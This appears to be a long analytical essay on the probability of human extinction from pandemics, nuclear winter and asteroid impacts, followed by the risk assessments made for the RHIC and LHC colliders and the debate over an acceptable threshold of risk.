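| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Pandemic | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Ruined infrastructure, severe cooling | Nuclear war with nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Ruined infrastructure, severe cooling | War with nuclear and biological weapons | Fairly unlikely |

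In *Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes*, "very unlikely" stands for a probability between 1% and 10%.

Rodriguez doubts that losing half the population would cause a worldwide collapse, but she works through what would follow if it did. The food and supplies left over would keep billions of people alive for several months to a year. She expects people to fight over them until only 10 to 100 million are left, for whom the remaining supplies might last from a year to more than a decade. She calls this the grace period, following Lewis Dartnell's book *The Knowledge*, and it would give people who have never farmed or fished time to learn. On these figures, at least 97% of the pandemic's survivors would die afterwards, but she still thinks extinction is exceedingly unlikely.

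Living off the land is hard to learn. The more than 100 men of the Franklin Expedition, stranded in the Arctic in the 1840s, slowly died in a region where the Inuit had hunted for millennia. Rodriguez replies that future survivors would have knives, lighters, tarpaulins and books. She found that a popular survival handbook covers almost all the techniques that could have saved such explorers. Between one and two billion people already live by subsistence farming, and she expects more than 50 million of them to have the skills and land to carry on.

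Rodriguez's second case resembles the 4,400-weapon war but is harsher. It starts with 800 million people, whereas Xia and colleagues found enough food for more than a billion after that war, even without trade. Rodriguez expects famine and violence to reduce the 800 million to somewhere between hundreds of thousands and hundreds of millions. Farming would continue in parts of Australia, New Zealand, South America and central Africa. A 1983 study estimated that fallout from a 10,000 Mt war would make about 30% of the Northern Hemisphere lethal to adults, which Rodriguez scales down to 7.5% for today's 2,500 Mt. Abandoned nuclear reactors might also melt down, but Australia has only one, and contamination on the scale of Chernobyl would cover about 2% of the country.

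If 800,000 people survived, there would in theory be enough food for at least 50 years, so it would spoil before it ran out. The danger is that the survivors would be too scattered. Geneticists often put the minimum viable population, the smallest group with enough genetic diversity to repopulate the Earth, at 100 to 1,000 people. If the 800,000 lived in bands of ten spread evenly over the world's land, each band would have an area about the size of Oxfordshire. Rodriguez thinks many bands would meet within a generation, at water sources, on roads and while scavenging in cities. Fuel would help them travel, since petrol stays usable for about five years and diesel for ten. A group below the minimum would not necessarily die out either, since some ten million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere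 between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

She also calculated how pessimistic a person would have to be to expect extinction. If n groups each have an independent probability p of dying out, the probability that they all die out is pⁿ. If the 800,000 live in 800 groups of 1,000, each with a 99% chance of dying out, the chance of extinction is 0.99^800, or about one in 3,000. With 80 groups of 10,000 and the same 99%, the chance of extinction is 45%. Rodriguez considers 99% too high for a group that large, and at 90% the chance of extinction falls to about one in 5,000.

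The calculation depends heavily on the word "independent", as she acknowledges. Suppose there is also a probability c of something that kills every group, such as a disease that persists everywhere. The chance of extinction becomes

c + (1 − c)pⁿ

If there is a 2% chance that a shared cause makes every group of survivors fail, dividing the survivors into more groups cannot bring the total risk below 2%. This shared risk is probably small in a nuclear war, because the damage is very uneven. A ten-kilometre asteroid darkens the whole planet at once, so low risk estimates that depend on having many separate groups are much less relevant.

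A commenter on the essay added that hungry people might hunt edible animals to extinction before their own numbers fell, and that modern crops might yield less than traditional varieties without fertiliser. Rodriguez spent only about an hour on whether scattered survivors would find each other, and she calls the essay a first step. It is more useful for judging how much would have to go wrong, which for a war alone is a great deal, than as a source of probabilities.

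### Why estimates for nuclear war differ so much

Vasco Grilo, a contractor for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), estimated that nuclear war has about a six in a trillion chance of causing human extinction in any year between 2025 and 2050. The calculation starts with three probabilities: a 1.31% chance each year that someone uses a nuclear weapon in war, a 4.22% chance that the war then leaves the world short of food, and a one in a million chance that the shortage kills everyone. A shortage here means too little food even if people ate the animal feed, wasted nothing at home and shared equally, which Grilo thinks would take at least 84 Tg of soot. Together the three give 5.5 × 10^-10. Grilo then took the geometric mean of this and a figure of 6.4 × 10^-14 based on the death tolls of past wars:

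√(5.5 × 10^-10 × 6.4 × 10^-14) ≈ 5.9 × 10^-12

The one-in-a-million figure comes from the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years. A critic pointed out that this is the risk in an ordinary year, but the calculation should use the risk in a year when humanity cannot feed itself. Grilo replied that only a food shortage would make humans as vulnerable as a typical mammal. This reply is hard to accept, because a typical mammal species in a typical year is not starving across its whole range.

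Luke Oman, one of the three scientists who ran ModelE in 2007, guessed that 150 Tg of soot would have a 0.001% to 0.01% chance of causing extinction, which is 10 to 100 times Grilo's figure. If the chance were 1% to 10%, as in Rodriguez's second case, Grilo's first calculation would give a yearly risk of 5.5 to 55 in a million. Using Rodriguez's range overstates the risk, because her second case probably involves more deaths than a typical food shortage would. In a forecasting tournament, the median estimate from people with strong forecasting records was equivalent to 3.6 in a million a year up to 2050, and the median from nuclear specialists was 43 in a million. Most of the gap between Grilo and the forecasters could therefore come from the chance of extinction they assume, for which nobody has good evidence.

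Very small estimates are also vulnerable to mistakes in the model. As another commenter argued, someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that the true risk is above one in 100,000 should not estimate it at less than one in a million. Grilo's figure makes sense as the result of a particular model, but it is too precise to use as a benchmark.

### What size of asteroid would kill everyone

Salotti (2022), in *Humanity extinction by asteroid impact*, chose 100 kilometres as the width of an asteroid that would threaten everyone. Such an asteroid would carry 4.7 × 10^26 joules, or about 110 billion Mt, some 1,600 times the energy of the K–Pg impact. Hot rock vapour would surround the Earth, surface temperatures would rise by up to several hundred degrees, and the top 200 metres of the oceans would boil. Years of darkness and centuries of cold would follow. Even then, Salotti considers extinction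 highly probable rather than certain, because some people might hold out in large shelters with their own energy, food and industry.

Salotti picked this size because it would leave no natural refuge, so it is not the smallest size that could cause extinction. Salotti relies on earlier studies for the view that safe places would remain after a ten-kilometre impact. An object 30 kilometres wide would have 27 times the energy of a ten-kilometre one at the same speed and density, and it is unclear whether any safe places would remain.

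No known near-Earth asteroid is close to 100 kilometres wide. The largest, Ganymed, is about 35. Over the next century the main danger at this size comes from long-period comets. Salotti estimates that about 1.5 of them cross the Earth's orbit, that each returns every 165,000 years or so, and that each has a 2.4 in a billion chance of hitting the Earth on each return. The chance of an impact in the next 100 years is then

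1.5 × (100 / 165,000) × 2.4 × 10^-9 ≈ 2.2 × 10^-12

Salotti allows for an error of one or two orders of magnitude.

Specialists disagree about whether humanity would survive the impact of a ten-kilometre asteroid. The philosopher Toby Ord treats an impact of that size as a threat to humanity's survival, while an anonymous reviewer of Grilo's work guessed that comets larger than ten kilometres would have a 20% chance of causing extinction. Rodriguez mentions asteroid impacts alongside nuclear winter, but her argument about food depends on farming remaining possible in some regions, and it would not be possible anywhere after a ten-kilometre impact.

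The survivors would depend on stored food. Suppose the world's stocks could feed four billion people for six months. The same food would feed one billion people through two years of darkness, or about 330 million through the six years until the soot cleared. Much of the food would burn on the first day, and most survivors would be nowhere near what was left. But even if people could reach only 0.1% of the original stocks, that would feed about 330,000 of them for six years. This number is above the range in which Rodriguez expects extinction to become likely, and large grain stores would also draw people together. Survivors would still need clean water, fuel and shelter from the cold. Some people would therefore probably survive a ten-kilometre impact, though the margin is far smaller than after a war.

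### Food with little or no sunlight

Stored food would keep survivors alive for a while, and several other foods could extend that time. The table is based on where each of these foods gets its energy and how much sunlight would remain, which would be about a third of normal in a nuclear winter and less than 1% after a ten-kilometre asteroid hits.

| Food | In a nuclear winter | In near-total darkness | What it needs |
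|---|---|---|---|
| Stored grain | Yes | Yes | Dry, intact stores |
| Hardy crops outdoors | In the warmer regions | No | A frost-free season and rain |
| Greenhouse crops | Yes, with lower yields | Only under lamps | Covers, water and perhaps heating |
| Seaweed | Yes, in suitable seas | No | Ropes, boats and nutrients |
| Mushrooms grown on wood | Yes | Yes | Unburnt wood |
| Single-cell protein from methane | Yes | Yes | Natural gas, tanks and power |

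Greenhouses and seaweed help with cold more than with darkness. A greenhouse keeps out frost, but its cover also blocks some of the remaining light. The sea cools more slowly than land, so seaweed can keep growing after crops on shore have frozen. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) reviews 152 studies of which places would best withstand global catastrophes. It reports that seaweed could supply a significant share of the world's calories, especially in South East Asia and off the Pacific coast of South and Central America. But if light at the surface fell below 1% of normal, seaweed, like wheat, would get too little to grow, and the water would absorb some of what was left.

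Some foods can be produced without sunlight if there is wood, gas or electricity. Mushrooms take their energy from dead wood, and engineers could convert paper mills to turn wood into sugar. Single-cell protein is a mass of edible microbes, some kinds of which live on methane, the main component of natural gas. Salotti adds the direct chemical production of sugar and bacteria that feed on hydrogen. After the impact of a ten-kilometre asteroid, though, fires might leave little wood for mushrooms or sugar.

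Growing ordinary crops under lamps would take a lot of electricity. A diet of 1,911 calories a day supplies about 93 watts. If 1% of the electricity ended up as food energy, each person would need about 9.3 kilowatts running day and night. The world now generates about 3,500 gigawatts on average, enough to feed only about 380 million people this way.

*Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* combined low-cost emergency foods into balanced diets for a nuclear winter and found no life-threatening deficiencies. That finding assumes an effective response that quickly expands production, and the study predicts mass starvation without preparation. Most foods that can be produced without sunlight require working factories. An undamaged country could build these in a nuclear winter, but few countries would be able to try after the impact of a ten-kilometre asteroid. Small groups would have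 to rely on stored grain and, where they had wood, on mushrooms grown on it.

### Islands that could still feed themselves

Islands far from the targets would have the best chance of keeping a whole society going after a war. Boyd and Wilson estimated post-war food production in 38 island nations by applying the percentage reductions from an early version of Xia's study. With 150 Tg of soot, only Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu would still produce 2,200 calories per person per day. Australia could feed another 85 million people and New Zealand another four million. Together the five could feed about 120 million, over 100,000 times a minimum viable population of 1,000. Boyd and Wilson revised their figures slightly before journal publication, but these conclusions did not change.

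An industrial society needs more than food to keep running. Ord wrote in 2020 that New Zealand would probably survive with most of its technology and institutions, but Boyd and Wilson think it could decline to something like eighteenth-century farming. The country has closed its only oil refinery and imports all its diesel. Trucks carry almost all its food, and only 1.2% of its vehicles are electric. It makes few of the spare parts it needs, and companies often fly in foreign specialists to repair essential machines. The milk powder it now exports could supply about 90% of its people's calories in a nuclear winter, but only while farmers and dairies had fuel.

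That outcome depends on how much trade survives. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply*, which looks for crops that could feed New Zealand through a nuclear winter, assumes that all trade stops, even with Australia. Australia produces more than three times as much energy as it uses, though much of it is coal and gas rather than diesel. Both countries would be better off if ships kept running between them. But Australia is an American ally and hosts the Pine Gap intelligence station, so it might be a target.

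Jehn and colleagues conclude that no place is safe from every global catastrophe, but that Australia withstands the widest range of them. They find no clear best place for surviving an asteroid impact, since the asteroid could land anywhere and an ocean strike would send tsunamis towards islands. After the impact of a ten-kilometre asteroid, even an undamaged island would lose the main advantage of its milder winters, because crops could not grow without light. Large food stores on high ground might help more, and the equatorial Andes are one suggested location.

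### How failures spread

Damage would also spread through trade, power and finance to places that no bomb or cold spell had reached. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* (2026), Nick Ritchie of the University of York argues that even a limited nuclear exchange could set off failures across these systems, because modern societies have built them for efficiency rather than resilience. Food prices would soar, and water and power systems could collapse far from any explosion. Governments would have to handle these failures at the time people most needed their help.

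A power cut, for example, stops the pumps that supply water and fuel. Without fuel, trucks cannot deliver food, water-treatment chemicals or parts for the power station, so each repair depends on another system that is also broken. A nuclear winter would make such failures more common. One study cited by Jehn and colleagues found that deep frost could damage most drinking-water systems north of 25°N, roughly the latitude of Miami.

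It is difficult to know where a cascade would stop. Most of the experts Rodriguez spoke to thought it exceedingly unlikely that all critical systems would fail everywhere, even with half the population dead, provided the infrastructure was intact. People also adapt. American car factories switched to making warplanes in the Second World War, and after Tambora erupted in 1815, Russian grain helped Europe avoid a worse famine. *Impact of the Tambora volcanic eruption of 1815 on islands* uses the same eruption as evidence about future catastrophes that block sunlight. But Tambora is better evidence about harvests than about the collapse of an industrial economy, because it left the world's governments and trade routes in place and most people then lived near the fields that fed them.

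### Whether industry would return

Rebuilding would be easier than industrialising for the first time because people would know what was possible. They would have books on germs, crop breeding, steam engines and electric motors. Ruined cities would also hold vast amounts of steel, copper and aluminium, already mined and refined. Melting down scrap aluminium takes about a twentieth of the energy needed to make the metal from ore.

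The main argument against recovery is that survivors would struggle to get fuel. Edwin Drake struck oil in Pennsylvania in 1859 at a depth of about 21 metres, but much of the remaining oil is kilometres underground or under the sea, where simple equipment can't reach it. Coal is less of a problem. Miners have exhausted many of the easy seams that fuelled Britain's industrial revolution, but thick seams remain near the surface in Wyoming, Australia and elsewhere, and opencast mines have already exposed some of them. Survivors could dig this coal with hand tools, though they would have to live near it or find a way to move it.

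Charcoal and running water could replace some of the coal. Brazil still makes some of its iron with charcoal, and hydroelectric dams need no fuel. But a dam's turbines and transformers need lubricants and spare parts. Engineers can also make a simple generator from scavenged copper wire much more easily than they can replace a national grid. A shortage of oil and coal would probably slow recovery and change its course, but it doesn't look like a permanent barrier.

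The number of survivors may matter more. Industry needs large markets and thousands of specialised trades, which 800,000 scattered people could not supply. If their numbers grew by 1% a year, they would take about 460 years to reach 80 million. At 0.1%, closer to the long-run average before industry, they would take about 4,600 years. Books might not last that long, and skills that nobody practises disappear much sooner. The 4,400-weapon war would probably leave enough people, and enough undamaged countries, for industry to continue somewhere or return within a few generations. A ten-kilometre asteroid might leave so few people that the population would take centuries or millennia to grow back. Rodriguez did not estimate the chance that survivors would never industrialise again, and any figure would be little more than a guess.

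### Enemies, leftover weapons and new governments

The causes of the two disasters would also affect what came afterwards. A war between the United States and Russia would destroy much of both countries, and the survivors would have reasons to hate each other. The world had about 12,500 warheads in 2023, so a war with 4,400 explosions would leave around 8,000, minus any destroyed in the attacks. Rodriguez doubts that people struggling to eat could use these weapons or kill scattered groups all over the world with them. She is less confident if the only habitable land left is a region such as Australia, where one more attack could reach everyone.

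Carl Shulman, who studies long-term risks to humanity, agreed with Grilo that nuclear war is unlikely to kill everyone directly, but replied that most of the danger is indirect. Shulman thinks a war could end international cooperation, release secret stocks of biological weapons while defences against them are in ruins, and destroy liberal democracies that might not arise again. Shulman's main example is a war that wrecks Russia and the NATO economies and leaves China dominant while powerful AI is being built. Shulman argues that this could make a permanent dictatorship much more likely, even without an extreme nuclear winter.

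Grilo answered that researchers have hardly studied how likely a permanent dictatorship is, and would not be surprised if the chance of nuclear war leading to one through AI were below one in 100 million this century. Neither Grilo nor Shulman derived a probability for it. Shulman's example also depends on which countries fight. In the 4,400-weapon scenario, China is also a target and loses almost its entire harvest. Still, a war can change who governs the world without coming close to killing everyone, and an estimate of extinction risk leaves out that harm.

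An asteroid impact, unlike a nuclear war, involves no enemy, and there may be time to prepare. Salotti estimates that we would typically have about 1,000 years' warning of a giant near-Earth asteroid, but no more than six years' warning of a long-period comet. With the six months' warning that Lubin and Cohen assume for a ten-kilometre object, governments could move grain to safer places and slaughter livestock to save feed, but they could not build many shelters. They might also quarrel, because a failed deflection attempt could shift the impact from one country to another, and someone would have to decide who got a place in a shelter.

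Sociologists have found that people mostly help each other after ordinary disasters, but Rodriguez doubts this would continue after a global one, when nobody could expect outside help. Some historical research gives more reason for hope. Jehn and colleagues cite work which found that societies with broad political participation and shared authority did better in the cold decades after 536, when volcanic eruptions dimmed the sun. Jehn and colleagues also found that democratic island nations controlled their borders more effectively during Covid-19 and had fewer deaths. In both cases, however, the institutions existed before the shock and survived it.

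The philosopher William MacAskill has suggested that the largest long-term effect of a nuclear war might be on the values of the civilisation that recovered. Those values would come largely from the countries that could still feed themselves. Of the countries that Jehn and colleagues rate highly, Australia and New Zealand are stable democracies, while Argentina and Brazil are more unequal and have histories of political instability. If a ten-kilometre asteroid hit, there might be no working national government anywhere. Whoever controlled the grain would decide who ate, and later institutions would probably grow out of those arrangements.

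## Collider experiments judged against the risk of an asteroid

In 2000, several people who shaped policy at the particle-physics laboratories Brookhaven, in New York State, and CERN, near Geneva, discussed using the risk of an asteroid impact to set a limit on acceptable risk. Critics feared that Brookhaven's new collider might destroy the Earth. The laboratory could argue that the experiment was safe enough to run if such a disaster was less likely than an asteroid wiping out humanity.

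### Compton's limit for the first atomic bomb

Physicists had faced a similar question in 1942, when Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb could fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air and release enough energy to spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer took the question to Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the bomb project. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported in a magazine that Compton had decided to stop the work if the chance of a global catastrophe was above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives the figure as one in three million. The physicist Adrian Kent's *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) and Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* give three in a million.

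Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made up the figure of three in a million "off the top of his head". Teller and two colleagues had shown that, however hot the bomb made the air, the air would lose energy faster than fusion could supply it. In their calculation the reaction dies out, and nobody could derive Compton's figure from that. They mentioned a remote possibility that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way, but gave no probability for it.

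Compton may never have given the figure. Many of Buck's quotations match Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, so Nautilus questions how much of the interview took place. Kent thinks Compton probably did give it, because he never corrected a story that made him look willing to gamble with humanity's future. If so, he thought a risk of about three in a million was just acceptable in a wartime race to build the bomb, and collider experiments have no such emergency to justify them.

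### The killer strangelet

Brookhaven designed the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) to smash gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. In July 1999 Scientific American published a letter asking whether the collider might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it would not, but mentioned another hypothetical danger, an object called a strangelet. He thought a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but newspapers covered the story. Brookhaven's director then asked four physicists to report on the possible disasters, and according to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), Wilczek was one of them. The four finished their report by the end of September and found no reason to delay the collider, as *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) recounts.

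Ordinary nuclei are made of up and down quarks. A strangelet would also contain many strange quarks. Strange quarks are heavier, but two quarks of the same type cannot occupy the same state, so adding a third type lets more quarks occupy low-energy states. Large lumps of this "strange matter" might therefore be more stable than ordinary nuclei.

A positively charged strangelet would collect electrons and sit harmlessly in matter like a heavy atom. A negatively charged one would attract and absorb a nucleus, which would make its charge positive. It might then capture electrons until its charge was negative again and absorb another nucleus. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, calculated that the strangelet would sink to the centre of the Earth once it weighed about 0.3 billionths of a gram. It might eventually turn the whole planet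 into a ball about 100 metres in radius.

*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, the Brookhaven panel's report by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, lists four conditions for a collision to produce a dangerous strangelet, a small lump of strange matter. Strange matter must be stable without outside pressure, strangelets must last long enough to come to rest, their most stable form must have a negative charge, and a collision must be able to make one. The panel thought each condition unlikely, especially the last, because strangelets would be cold and dense while the collisions are extremely hot. Extrapolating from earlier experiments, the panel estimated that a typical dangerous strangelet would appear once in 10^46 collisions. RHIC was due to produce about 2 × 10^11 collisions in ten years, so the chance of making one would be about 2 × 10^-35.

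### Evidence from the Moon and supernovae

That estimate relies on theories about a kind of matter that nobody has seen, so both groups also looked for natural collisions like those at RHIC. Cosmic rays include heavy nuclei, and the Moon has no atmosphere to stop them. Over five billion years, iron nuclei have hit iron in the Moon's surface about 10^28 times, at energies at least as high as those of an older Brookhaven accelerator. If any of these collisions had made a dangerous strangelet that came to rest, the Moon would now be strange matter.

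RHIC's beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could come out almost at rest, whereas one made by a cosmic ray hitting a stationary nucleus would fly off at high speed and probably break up in later collisions. Jaffe and colleagues allowed for this by counting only one lunar collision in a million, which leaves 10^22. If the chance of a dangerous strangelet were much above one in 10^22 per collision, the Moon would probably not have survived. Multiplying that chance by RHIC's 2 × 10^11 collisions gives an upper limit of 2 × 10^-11 on the chance of producing a dangerous strangelet there over ten years.

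This limit assumes that iron is as dangerous as gold and that collisions at lower energies are as dangerous as those at RHIC. If only collisions at RHIC's energies count, the limit for iron rises to about 10^-5, because cosmic rays with that much energy are rarer. For gold and similarly heavy nuclei hitting iron at the lower energies, the limit is 2 × 10^-6. For those nuclei at RHIC's energies, there is no useful limit, because the Moon has had only about as many relevant collisions as RHIC would produce in ten years.

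Dar and colleagues looked instead at cosmic rays that hit each other in space. Occasionally two heavy nuclei collide almost head-on with nearly equal energies, as they do at RHIC. A slow strangelet made this way would drift in the gas between the stars until it became part of a new star, which it would then consume, causing something like a supernova. A typical galaxy has about five supernovae every thousand years, and the group judged that astronomers would have noticed if strangelets raised that rate by half. The chance of making a dangerous strangelet must therefore be below 10^-19 per collision, or 2 × 10^-9 a year at RHIC. The limit is a hundred times weaker if a strangelet would take billions of years to consume the Earth.

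The Moon argument fails if every strangelet emerges almost at rest relative to the centre of mass of the two colliding nuclei, because strangelets produced on the Moon would then move too fast to survive. The supernova argument fails if strangelets last more than a ten-millionth of a second but decay long before they could become part of a star. Both arguments fail only if strangelets meet both conditions. Jaffe and colleagues considered these assumptions contrived, but admitted that observations alone could not give a completely satisfactory limit. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (Kent, 2000) found more loopholes, though none of them weakened the theoretical case that the collider was safe.

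### Why a bound is not an estimate

These figures are upper bounds, the largest risks consistent with what people have observed, rather than estimates of the probable risk. Dar and colleagues' figure would be the same even if strangelets could not exist, and on current theory the true risk is zero. Kent argues that anyone relying on a bound alone should ask whether they would go ahead if the risk were exactly that high.

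Both groups at first made their bounds sound more reassuring than they were. Dar and colleagues wrote that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years, though a yearly risk of 2 × 10^-9 would mean about a 63% chance of destroying the Earth in that time. The first version of the Brookhaven report had weaker lunar bounds and described even a risk of one in 10,000 over ten years as leaving "a comfortable margin of error".

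Kent suggests how the panel might have made this mistake. If RHIC were almost certain to make a dangerous strangelet, about 10,000 would already have formed on the Moon, and the Moon's chance of surviving would be e^-10,000, which is practically zero. But if RHIC had a one in 10,000 chance of making one, only about one would have formed on the Moon, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving. The Moon's survival is overwhelming evidence against a high risk but weak evidence against a risk of one in 10,000. The panel's revised bounds still allow a 37% chance that the Moon would survive, and they would have to be three times higher to give 95% confidence.

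After Kent's criticism, the panel tightened its calculations by a factor of ten, removed the reassuring phrases and said it would not try to decide what risk was acceptable. Kent understood that the government had approved RHIC partly because of the first version, and he knew of no attempt to renew the approval.

### The asteroid test

Under what Kent calls the argument of dominant risk, a new man-made risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the risks people already face. A stricter version counts only natural risks that people cannot avoid. Kent considers large asteroid impacts the greatest known natural extinction risk that scientists can estimate reasonably well. He puts the chance of a ten-kilometre impact at 10^-8 a year, and lowers the extinction risk by up to another factor of ten because some people might survive. Under the resulting asteroid test, a man-made extinction risk is acceptable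 if it is below about 10^-9 a year. A more cautious version requires it to be far below that.

The table shows the test applied to the bounds for RHIC, then repeated with the frequency of one-kilometre impacts, about 1.3 to 1.8 × 10^-6 a year.

| Bound | Over ten years | Per year | Against 10^-9 a year | Against one-kilometre impacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaffe and colleagues: iron, lower energies | 2 × 10^-11 | 2 × 10^-12 | Passes | Passes |
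| Dar and colleagues: main bound | 2 × 10^-8 | 2 × 10^-9 | Twice the limit | Passes |
| Dar and colleagues: slow destruction | 2 × 10^-6 | 2 × 10^-7 | 200 times the limit | Passes |
| Jaffe and colleagues: gold, lower energies | 2 × 10^-6 | 2 × 10^-7 | 200 times the limit | Passes |
| Jaffe and colleagues: iron, RHIC energies | 10^-5 | 10^-6 | 1,000 times the limit | Passes narrowly |
| Jaffe and colleagues: gold, RHIC energies | None | None | Fails | Fails |

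Dar and colleagues' main bound is so close to the limit that a small change in the asteroid rate can change whether it passes. At the newer rate of one ten-kilometre impact every 250 to 500 million years, or 2 to 4 × 10^-9 a year, the bound is just within the limit if such an impact would kill everyone. If the impact had only a one in ten chance of doing so, the bound would be five to ten times too high.

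With one-kilometre impacts as the benchmark, the same bound passes by a factor of more than 600, and even the weakest numerical bound passes. But this comparison treats an impact that would leave most people alive as equal to a strangelet disaster that would kill everyone. It also uses the long-run rate of impacts. The remaining risk from undiscovered asteroids is between one in 12 million and one in 5 million a year, and against that benchmark the weakest numerical bound is 5 to 12 times too high. Another possible benchmark is an impact that would almost certainly kill everyone, such as Salotti's 100-kilometre object, which has a chance of about 2 × 10^-14 a year. Dar and colleagues' main bound is about 100,000 times higher than that.

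The test has some advantages when the asteroid would cause extinction. Both disasters then have the same outcome, so nobody has to decide how much future generations are worth. Scientists can also calculate the limit before an experiment, without asking the physicists who want to run it what risk they would accept. A risk below the limit would add little to the danger people already live with. Kent found that many thoughtful people considered some version of the test reasonable.

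Kent himself did not see why one risk should justify another. Almost everyone now alive will die within 120 years, but an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year could not defend itself by saying that many more people die of natural causes. Asteroid impacts are also avoidable, and a government that pays to find and deflect asteroids has not accepted the risk as tolerable. Another weakness is that the test covers only one project at a time, so a thousand projects that each just passed would together carry a risk of about one in a million a year.

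### Stricter standards

Kent proposed starting from expected deaths. With a world population of six billion, Dar and colleagues' main bound allows for up to 120 expected deaths over RHIC's ten years, and Jaffe and colleagues' weakest numerical bound allows for 60,000. Kent thought that nobody would approve RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people, and guessed that most people would set the limit at around ten deaths or fewer. He argued that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as a certainty of killing the expected number, since people and governments are usually risk-averse. Álvaro De Rújula, one of Dar's co-authors, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. But without that multiplication, a one in a million chance of killing five people looks the same as a one in a million chance of killing everyone.

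Judged by expected deaths, the asteroid test is fairly lax. A risk of 10^-9 a year means six expected deaths a year, or 60 over ten years.

Kent derived a much stricter limit from British rules on nuclear waste. Regulators wanted the yearly chance of a serious accident at a disposal site to be below one in a million, and such an accident would typically kill fewer than ten people. Killing six billion people is about a billion times worse than killing five, so the equivalent limit for a global catastrophe is 10^-15 a year. Kent then considered people not yet born. If ten billion people lived on Earth at a time, each for a century, for another billion years, extinction would prevent 10^17 lives, and the limit would fall to 10^-22 a year.

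The comparison with nuclear waste depends on the rule's purpose. The weakest numerical bound for RHIC is right at the limit if the rule is meant to keep each person's risk below one in a million a year, but a billion times too high if it is meant to limit expected deaths. Kent's interpretation, based on expected deaths, makes more sense for a disaster that would kill everyone at once, but people who accept the original rule don't have to accept a limit of 10^-15 a year.

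In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, a paper about AI, Price (2023) puts the rate of serious accidents at about one per ten million commercial flights and suggests this as a very crude upper limit for a risk to the whole species. That limit is a hundred times higher than the asteroid limit if a year of an experiment counts as one flight.

### Benefits and paralysis

Critics of Kent's approach say that it counts the possible harm from an experiment but ignores the benefits. RHIC was likely to advance basic science, and its discoveries had a small chance of eventually saving many lives. Kent agrees that this might justify a limit looser than 10^-15. But the example of 120 deaths already allows for the benefits, because people would reject RHIC if it meant that many deaths, even if they valued its science. A laboratory that appeals to benefits also admits that the risk might not be negligible, which Brookhaven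 had not done.

Others worry that strict limits would stop almost all human activity. Kent replies that regulators already apply limits of one in a million, and that nobody had tried very hard to do better for RHIC. He argues that physicists could have done more theoretical work and started with cautious experiments to test their understanding before running the collider at full power. He would reconsider the limit if it proved impossible to apply consistently, but wants specific examples first.

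A related objection is that nobody can even prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, answer that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do so, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster. The same answer doesn't work for a collider if physicists have described a specific way it might destroy the Earth.

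### The safety review of the Large Hadron Collider

By 2008 the main worry about CERN's new Large Hadron Collider (LHC) was that it would make microscopic black holes. The RHIC panel had calculated that gravity was far too weak for its collider to make one, but some newer theories with extra dimensions of space suggested that the LHC might.

The LHC would also collide heavy nuclei, at about 30 times RHIC's energy. Dar and colleagues' method gave a bound on the strangelet risk there of one in 10,000 a year, about 50,000 times weaker than for RHIC. That bound is too weak to pass the asteroid test, even when the test uses one-kilometre impacts. Dar and colleagues had suggested finding better arguments before the experiment began.

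CERN asked five physicists, four of them its own, to update a safety study it had commissioned, which was published in 2003. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) estimates that cosmic rays hitting the Earth have already carried out the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programmes. Because a fast, electrically neutral black hole created by cosmic rays could pass straight through the Earth, the physicists also considered white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop one. If such black holes were both stable and dangerous, they would have destroyed many of these stars long ago.

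Ellis and colleagues also had several years of results from RHIC. Its collisions produced particles in the proportions expected at 1.6 trillion degrees, a temperature at which a strangelet would be about as likely to form as an ice cube. Strangelets were even less likely at the LHC, because its collisions would be at least as hot and the surplus of matter over antimatter needed to form a strangelet would be spread more thinly. The group found "no basis for any conceivable threat". They did not set a limit on acceptable risk or use the asteroid test.

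### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

One member of the group, Michelangelo Mangano, spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities below 10^-40, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Ord and colleagues argue that such a number is only the chance of disaster if the safety argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the total probability is

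P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose a report gives the risk of disaster as one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is wrong. If disaster has a one in a thousand chance of happening when the report is wrong, the total risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

Dar and colleagues' argument has about 30 steps. If each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being wrong. RHIC could then meet the asteroid limit of 10^-9 a year only if the yearly chance of disaster were below about one in 3 million when the argument is wrong. The supernova argument alone cannot justify a figure that low, though the theoretical case against strangelets might.

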